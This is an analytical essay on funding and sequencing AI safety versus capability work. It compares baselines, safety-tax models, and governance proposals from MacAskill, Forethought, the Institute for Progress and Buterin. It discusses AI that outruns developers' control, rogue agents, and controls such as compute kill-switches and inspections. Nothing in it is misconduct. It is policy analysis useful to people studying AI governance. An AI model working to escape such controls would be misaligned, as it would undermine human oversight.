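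A change to Soares's model shows how AI could speed up alignment research a lot and still leave less time to spare. Adding copies of an AI can't shorten the four 25-year pieces of serial work, but a faster or better researcher might. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that each AI researcher may improve its judgement much faster than people do, apart from any increase in numbers. Suppose AI does half of each piece ten times as fast, while the other half still depends on human judgement and slow experiments. Each piece then takes 12.5 + 1.25, or 13.75 years. If AI also doubles the speed of capability research, AGI arrives in 13 years instead of 26, before the serial work is finished.

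*Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* makes a similar case against relying on AI research assistants. It notes that Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, recognised in 2022 that an assistant built for alignment might be close in design to a system that speeds up AI progress more than alignment.

Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* gives reasons for more optimism. Carlsmith regards much empirical alignment research as ordinary science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating. He thinks conceptual research is harder to evaluate, but that automated empirical researchers could do a lot to test and improve the AI systems that attempt it. If he is right, progress on the shareable work could shorten the serial work, and Soares would be wrong to model the two as separate.

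People who study automation disagree about what will remain scarce. Anthropic had nine agents spend a total of 800 hours over five days, at a cost of about $18,000, studying how weak models can supervise stronger ones. The researchers concluded that the main difficulty in alignment research was shifting from proposing and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, thinks the scarce skills are turning vague concerns into precise questions and choosing which directions matter, and considers this unlikely to change within 18 months. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* argues that more capable AI will not by itself provide the institutional capacity to use it well, and therefore disputes forecasts that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

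These views all suggest to a funder that someone who improves a benchmark score will be easier to replace than someone who decides what the benchmark should measure. The evidence is still thin, since one study looked at failures with existing tests and the other claims are mostly predictions. But it is enough to make a grant for improving benchmark scores look less valuable than it did a few years ago.

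### Choosing without an agreed default

A funder can avoid some of these disputes by comparing the options available to it, such as two projects competing for the same grant. Some uncertainty then no longer affects the choice. For instance, if two theoretical projects would both take five years and become useless when AGI arrives, the funder may be able to choose between them without forecasting the date.

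The options may also include different versions of the same project. In the table above, the project raises the risk by 0.3 points if a company would otherwise do the work. If the researchers can publish the safety part and keep the capability part private, the project gains one unit-year of safety and none of capability, and it lowers the risk by 0.1 points. But secrecy means that fewer people can check or build on the work, and some safety ideas make little sense without the design they apply to. Still, funding a project and publishing all its results are separate decisions, and each has its own baseline.

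When the choice depends on the baseline, the funder can check whether its ranking of projects holds under several baselines. The next table compares the mixed project with two others, using the same invented values for a unit-year. The theory project produces one unit of safety that others would take four to six years to produce. The benchmark project produces two units, which others would produce in a year, three months or one month, depending on the baseline. The last column assumes that AI agents would deliver the mixed project's safety part a month later and its capability part three months later.

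| Project | Change in risk if other groups are the alternative | If a company is | If AI agents are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed safety and capability | −1.0 points | +0.3 points | +0.07 points |
| Theory | −0.6 points | −0.5 points | −0.4 points |
| Benchmark | −0.2 points | −0.05 points | −0.02 points |

The theory project is better than the benchmark project in every column, so a funder who can afford only one project can reject the benchmark project without deciding which baseline is right. The choice between the theory project and the mixed project does depend on the baseline. The mixed project is better on average only if the chance that other groups are the baseline exceeds a threshold between 54% and 67%, depending on how the remaining probability is divided between the company and the agents. People who disagree about the default path may well agree that this chance is below 50%,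 in which case they can agree to fund the theory project.

This check depends on the choice of baselines and the accuracy of the estimates for each project. If the theory has only a one-in-five chance of working, its average effect falls to −0.12, −0.10 and −0.08 points across the three baselines, and the benchmark project becomes better if other groups are the alternative. A ranking that holds under all three baselines can still be wrong if they share a mistaken assumption.

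Another approach is to prefer work that is useful whichever path the world takes. Better ways to check alignment research would probably help whether humans or agents do most of it, and whether safety work comes early or late. But a project that helps on only one path is sometimes the better choice. Suppose a flexible project lowers the risk by 0.3 points on either of two paths, while a specialised one lowers it by 1 point on one path and has no effect on the other. The specialised project is better on average if its path is more than 30% likely.

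The flexible project is a reasonable choice for a funder who has no idea what that chance is. Two funders who coordinate can do better if each backs a project specialised for a different path. One of those projects lowers the risk by 1 point whichever path the world takes, while two flexible projects together would lower it by about 0.6 points.

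## Proposals to reorder AI development and the baselines they assume

So far the funder has been choosing between single projects. Several groups have proposed ways for governments and large foundations to change the order in which whole classes of AI capability arrive. These groups share many goals, but they compare their plans with different alternatives. A plan can lose much of its appeal if the alternative it is compared with turns out to be unrealistic.

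### Holding back AI that does AI research

Many plans for managing advanced AI would put all frontier development inside one international project. Companies could not train models above a set amount of computing power on their own, which would stop them from building the most helpful systems as well as the most dangerous ones. In January 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill suggested a narrower monopoly in *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, a note for Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. Under his plan, the international project would control only training runs that exceeded the threshold and aimed at certain capabilities, such as meaningfully automating AI research or chip design, or producing something like an engineered pathogen. Companies could continue to train all other models.

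MacAskill singles out AI research because he expects progress to become extremely fast once AI can do all of that research. At that speed, developers could go from systems they can easily control to ones they can't before anyone has time to adapt, and a small lead over rivals could become a decisive one. He also wants governments to speed up what he calls "artificial wisdom", which includes AI for forecasting, policy analysis, moral deliberation, finding mutually beneficial agreements and teaching people quickly. Ideally, AI would become superhuman in these areas, as it already is at chess, before more general or more dangerous systems exist. Governments could pay for this through grants and prizes, or by promising to buy access to any AI that passes an agreed test.

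His main comparison is with the blanket version of the same international project. Both options are policies that states could adopt, so he doesn't need to know what would happen to AI without either. He does have to assume that states will agree to an international project at all, which looks unlikely while the American president opposes even a slowdown.

MacAskill thinks the limits are enforceable because only a few companies can afford such large training runs. Inspectors could test models during training or work inside the companies. The law wouldn't need a complete list of banned capabilities, just as fraud laws don't list every possible fraud. He expects few violations, since companies could still earn large profits from permitted AI and would risk severe penalties for breaking the rules.

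This last point seems too optimistic. If AI already does a growing share of the work of building its successors, as Amodei reports, the rule would take away a company's fastest way to improve all its products, including the permitted ones. The rule would also be hard to apply to programming assistants, because a model that can write a bank's software can probably write much of the code for training another model.

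### Preparing the tools in advance

Forethought's earlier work on AI tools for existential security, published in 2025, does not depend on a monopoly. It recommends speeding up three groups of applications: those that help people understand what is coming, those that help them cooperate, and those that address a particular danger, such as systems that detect new pathogens. General progress in AI will eventually make most of these tools possible, but supporters can bring them about sooner by collecting the data they will need, building the software around them and persuading future users to adopt them. Supporters can also try to convince whoever controls large amounts of computing power to use it for these applications early.

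A single foundation can do much of this without anyone's permission, whereas delaying a dangerous capability may require agreement among all its developers. But as with single projects, gaining a few months matters most when it puts a protection in place before the danger arrives. For example, a few months would matter for DNA order screening if it would otherwise arrive just after a model that can design dangerous viruses.

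### Path dependence and missing markets

*Preparing for Launch*, an essay by Fist, Burga and Hwang for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, starts its case for public investment from path dependence. AI that finds security holes can help attackers or defenders, and a lot may depend on which use somebody develops first. AI also improves fastest in fields with plenty of data and quick ways to check answers, so releasing a scientific dataset or building a good test can change which capability comes first.

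The essay combines this with a forecast about markets. Companies have little reason to repeat other people's scientific studies, test medicines they can't patent or build defences that protect everyone whether or not they pay. The "default path", in the essay's words, may therefore bring the benefits too late and fail to protect people from new threats. The essay introduces a collection of projects that companies are unlikely to carry out by themselves. The Institute for Progress has since added technology for verifying AI agreements. Its *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* recommends a consortium of government and industry, prize competitions and a data centre whose activity outsiders can fully verify.

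Path dependence and market neglect are separate arguments, and they are less compatible than they first appear. The argument from path dependence requires only that there be at least two possible orders and a way to influence which one occurs. The argument from neglect requires predicting what companies won't do, which is harder if small early events can change the course of AI. The institute's own example is the transformer, which Google's researchers developed while the company was trying to improve its search results and sell more advertisements.

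The essay also cites encouraging precedents, including Operation Warp Speed, in which the American government helped companies develop a Covid vaccine in nine months, more than ten times as fast as usual. This shows that money and flexible rules can make a protection available sooner. But the pandemic had already begun, and everyone knew which virus the vaccine had to stop. Raising as much money to guard against a danger that many people doubt would be much harder.

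Unlike Bostrom's original principle, the institute's plan also covers technologies that people need for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. The essay cites an estimate that achievable medical technologies, including a tuberculosis vaccine for adults, could together save about 3.6 million lives a year. On this view, slowing technology has a downside even if it reduces existential risk.

### The precedent of low-emission energy

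Sandbrink and colleagues offer low-emission energy as a precedent. Governments have funded research on it, subsidised buyers and put a price on pollution. Germany's renewable energy law of 2000, for example, guaranteed owners of new solar panels an above-market price for their electricity for twenty years. The cost of electricity from new large solar plants fell by roughly nine-tenths between 2009 and 2019, partly because manufacturers gained experience as sales grew. Sandbrink and colleagues want governments and funders to take similar measures with other technologies, funding protective ones and using regulation to delay dangerous ones.

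The baseline here is a market in which polluters don't pay for the damage they cause. We don't need a detailed forecast of energy technology to see that such a market will produce too much pollution. Governments also didn't have to know which clean technology would succeed, since they could support several, and a carbon price applies equally to every tonne of emissions, whatever produced it.

AI risk has no standard unit like the tonne of carbon dioxide, so a tax on catastrophic risk would have to fall on something easier to measure, such as computing power. Developers would then find ways to build dangerous systems with less of it. Climate damage also builds up over decades, so a substitute that arrives late still helps, whereas a late protection against AI may not help at all if AI poses a step risk.

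### Defence without a central defender

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, introduced *defensive acceleration*, or d/acc, in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). The essay describes humanity as having dangers behind it and "multiple paths forward", some good and some bad. None of these paths is the default, but Buterin doesn't expect the pursuit of profit to lead to the good ones automatically.

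Vitalik Buterin wants protections against disease, cyberattacks and misinformation to come sooner and to work without a trusted authority. In *d/acc* (2025), he argued that the strongest tend to end up ruling a world where attack is easy, while easy defence helps democracies survive. Many of these protections bring in little money if anyone can copy them, so he has experimented with new ways for large groups to fund public goods.

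In that essay, Buterin also answered critics who said that AI might arrive too soon for this plan. His first choice was to make people legally liable for harm. He suggested holding liable the users and developers of AI, as well as the owners of equipment that an AI takes over to cause a catastrophe. This would give a company with insecure servers a reason to secure them before anyone knew what the attack would look like.

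If liability wasn't enough, Buterin wanted the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical time. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed an approval each week. The approval would apply to every chip or none, so a government couldn't shut down everyone else's chips while keeping its own army's running. Buterin calls both measures stopgaps, because within about five years a laptop will probably be able to do what only a supercomputer can do now. The pause is valuable only if people use it to build defences, and some of those defences may need the chips it switches off.

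By November 2026 he also favoured building data centres more slowly. Frances (2026) reports in *Crypto Bubble Check* that he argued better algorithms would let today's data centres do in four years what bigger ones could do in two, and that people need the extra time to prepare for cyberattacks and biological risks. He expected a one-year slowdown in AI to delay science by much less than a year, since other things also hold research back. His baseline is therefore a world in which data centres are built faster.

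Later that month, Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, criticised a strategy called "Plan C", which the blogger Scott Alexander wants to keep available. Under this plan, AI companies that care about safety would race ahead of the others and pause together just before their systems became extremely dangerous. They would then use their lead to make one system safe, and release it just before their rivals caught up. The plan relies on the baseline of an action, here what would happen if the careful companies did not race. If reckless companies will build superintelligence anyway, it may be better for careful ones to build it first.

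Buterin replies that he expects several companies following Plan C to end up racing each other, each treating the others' speed as a threat, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026). He would rather distribute defensive AI widely so that no organisation gains a decisive advantage. He has also suggested dividing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, between different countries.

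The two sides disagree partly about whose choices they are trying to guide. Alexander's plan takes the behaviour of reckless companies as given, while Buterin compares a world where everyone races with one where nobody does. His comparison doesn't require a default path, and it is a good argument for a shared rule. But it doesn't address what a careful company should do if its rivals ignore the rule, which is the situation Plan C is for.

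### Working on safety where it costs the most

The *safety tax*, or alignment tax, is the extra cost of building a safe AI system rather than an unsafe one. *Alignment tax*, an EA Forum entry, describes Paul Christiano's distinction between getting developers to pay this tax, for example by helping them coordinate, and reducing it. Developers can reduce the tax by making existing methods easier to align or by speeding up methods that are already easier to align. The second approach is a form of differential development.

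Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Safety tax functions* lets the tax vary with capability. Engineers can solve some problems once and then reuse the solution cheaply, as they do with codes that correct errors in noisy signals. Computer security needs more work every time the technology advances, and many problems have some of both features. Cotton-Barratt measures capability and safety by the total work that has gone into each, so that:

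safety tax at a given capability = total safety work needed there ÷ total capability work needed to get there

He thinks the tax will typically peak and then settle at a lower level. Developers will find it hardest to keep up if the peak is high, comes suddenly or lasts long. His follow-up, "AI Safety Tax Dynamics", argues that the peak for AI probably comes when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. That is plausible, since weaker systems can do less damage and much stronger ones might do most of the safety work themselves. It would then make sense to put extra effort into safety just before that stage.

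The table below compares two paths using invented figures. On the steady path, researchers do 0.45 units of safety work for every unit of capability work. On the other, they do little safety work at first and then a lot before the peak.

| Capability work so far | Safety work needed | Safety tax | Done on the steady path | Done on the path that prepares for the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units | 1 unit | 5% | 9 units | 2 units |
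| 40 units | 8 units | 20% | 18 units | 10 units |
| 60 units | 36 units | 60% | 27 units (9 short) | 38 units |
| 80 units | 40 units | 50% | 36 units (4 short) | 42 units |
| 100 units | 45 units | 45% | 45 units | 45 units |

Both paths include the same total amount of work, so if researchers do ten units a year, both reach the last row after 14.5 years. The steady path, however, is unsafe around the peak. The path that prepares for the peak reaches 60 units of capability about a year later than the steady one, then catches up. In the earlier model, more safety work before deployment always meant later deployment, but when the need for safety work has a peak, researchers may only have to delay one stage.

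As before, the comparison doesn't need a default path, but it does need an estimate of how much safety work each level of capability requires. That estimate is a forecast about how the technology works rather than what people will choose to do, and it could still be badly wrong. Cotton-Barratt notes that nobody may know how hard AI safety is, in which case the work required at the peak could be far more or far less than 36 units.

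A tool that reduces the tax can also help. If it cut the required safety work by nine units from the third row onwards, the steady path would be safe throughout. It would arrive too late if researchers had already done 80 units of capability work. A grant for the tool also achieves less if developers are already preparing for the peak.

Developers may be able to afford very expensive safety measures if they need them for only a few tasks. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, a forum post from June 2026, proposes reserving expensive, very safe systems for tasks that could lead to catastrophe, which make up less than 1% of the total. If those systems cost ten times as much and handle 1% of tasks, average costs rise by only 9%. A company could probably afford that without losing many customers, provided it can recognise the dangerous tasks in advance.

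### How much foresight the plans require

All of these plans require somebody to judge which capabilities will protect people, and officials may not be good at it. The Institute for Progress acknowledges that technological forecasts have a poor record. In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann recognized the potential of semiconductors and the danger of climate change, but he expected cheap nuclear energy to become widespread. OpenAI worked on video games and robotics before it turned to language models.

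The institute proposes putting off some decisions and preparing to make them quickly. For example, when it wrote the essay, it would have been extremely expensive to prove mathematically that all the software in critical infrastructure was secure. AI might suddenly make this affordable, so the institute recommends measuring AI's progress at such tasks and fixing slow government purchasing rules in the meantime. It also hopes that signs of new capabilities inside AI companies will give everyone else some warning before those capabilities spread. This approach should work better for software, which defenders can update quickly, than for diseases. Vaccines and air disinfection take time to deploy, so the institute also wants companies that make DNA to screen their orders and customers.

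Buterin proposes rules that depend less on today's technology. He points out that a 2024 California bill applied to models costing over $100 million to train, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek soon trained a very good one for about $6 million. MacAskill's threshold could go out of date in the same way. Liability avoids this problem because it applies to any method that causes harm, although the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter a developer who doesn't believe a catastrophe is possible.

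Another response is to look for policies that don't depend on one forecast. *AI Preparedness*, by the European think tank CFG, offers twenty options intended to work across five scenarios, which range from a plateau in AI progress to AI that automates its own improvement. This approach reduces the need for foresight but may exclude measures that are extremely valuable in only one scenario.

### Tools that may be coming anyway

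Some readers doubted that the tools in Forethought's 2025 proposal needed extra support, because politicians, executives and academics would all like better forecasts, and companies would pay for AI that helps them negotiate a merger. This objection applies the problem of replaceability to a whole class of technology. One reader wanted to concentrate instead on automating safety research, which companies have less reason to fund.

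The proposal's defenders replied that these tools might not be among the most profitable for developers to build, and that getting them even slightly sooner could matter. They also noted that the objection applies to automated safety research, since whoever is winning the AI race has an obvious interest in it. The defenders are right that a short gain can be enough, but only for tools that arrive at about the same time as the danger.

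*Preparing for Launch* avoids much of this objection by choosing projects that companies have little reason to undertake, but this makes the value of its list depend more on what companies do. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that using AI for defence would be a primary focus of the company's deployment efforts (quoted in Willison 2026). If OpenAI follows through, a public programme to find and repair security holes will add less than it would have in 2025, except in systems the company has no reason to protect.

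### Helpful AI that speeds up dangerous AI

Helpful and dangerous systems use many of the same methods. MacAskill admits that someone might give a permitted model a prohibited capability by training it a little further, but he thinks the benefits of helpful capabilities could still justify slightly more risk from dangerous ones. Forethought's 2025 proposal carries less of this risk where it is limited to collecting specialised data and building software around existing models, because neither makes AI much more capable in general.

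In the safety tax example, the tool lowered the safety work needed at the peak from 36 units to 27, the amount researchers on the steady path had already done. Suppose the tool also speeds up capability research, so that they have done only 22 units by the peak. They are then five units short, which is better than the nine they would have lacked without the tool. If they have done only 15, they are twelve units short and the tool has made things worse.

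In the same statement, Pachocki similarly warned that although people will need powerful AI to protect infrastructure and stop rogue agents, this need must not become "an excuse for recklessness". Buterin's plan would partly address this by slowing the growth of computing power while speeding up defences. The institute relies more on directing progress towards useful fields, and it supports export controls to slow China rather than AI in general.

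### When the defender is the danger

A state can turn a protective technology against its own citizens. Sensors that track an epidemic may also track people, and AI that helps a government enforce agreements could also help it make citizens obey. Forethought acknowledged in 2025 that some coordination tools could help a small group take and keep power, and that tools for making binding commitments could also make threats more credible.

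Buterin is the most wary of plans that assume the authorities are safe. He notes that governments funded research on making viruses more dangerous, which may have caused the Covid pandemic. He illustrates a better defence with an imagined epidemic in 2042. People carry pocket devices that test the air for the virus, buildings filter their air, and cryptography lets the devices share data without revealing who supplied it, so nobody has to trust a ministry with a record of everyone's movements. But the switch he proposes for AI chips would concentrate power, and requiring signatures from three bodies protects people only if those bodies are independent.

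MacAskill's plan would give one international project a monopoly on the most dangerous kinds of AI. To address worries about power, he would give everyone else access to many other advanced systems, which would also reduce other countries' incentive to race. Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, worries much more about such monopolies. He wants broad access to AI because it lets defenders secure their own systems, and he thinks attempts to control AI could themselves lead to totalitarianism. Yet he says he would reconsider if he believed that a model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. MacAskill's limits are meant for a world where that may be true, so the choice between the two approaches depends heavily on how likely it is.

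### Which arguments need a default path

Most of the proposals combine an argument that needs no default path with another that depends on what would happen without the policy.

| Argument | What it compares | Does it need a forecast of what markets will neglect? |
|---|---|---|
| Limit only AI that automates AI research | A narrow international monopoly and a broad one | No |
| Pay for forecasting and negotiation tools | When the tools arrive with and without the money | Yes |
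| Act early because AI is path-dependent | Two orders that could both happen | No |
| Fund projects that companies won't | Public funding and what companies would build | Yes |
| Spread defences widely | The same defences with and without central control | No |
| Prepare for the peak in the safety tax | Two ways of timing safety work | No, but it needs a forecast of how hard safety is |
| Make developers pay for harm | A market with liability or taxes and one without | Only that the harm would otherwise go unpaid |

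If no default path existed in any sense, the arguments marked "No" would be just as strong. We could still prefer a narrow monopoly to a broad one, or air filters in every building to a single surveillance agency. The case for a particular subsidy would be harder to make, because it depends on what companies would have done without the money, but it requires only a local forecast. An official can predict that no company will test a medicine it can't patent, even if the official has no idea what the rest of AI development will look like.

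The proposal in the last row is the least sensitive to mistakes about the baseline. If the government subsidises a tool that companies were about to build, it wastes the money, but if it makes developers liable for harm and they turn out to be careful anyway, they will rarely have to pay.
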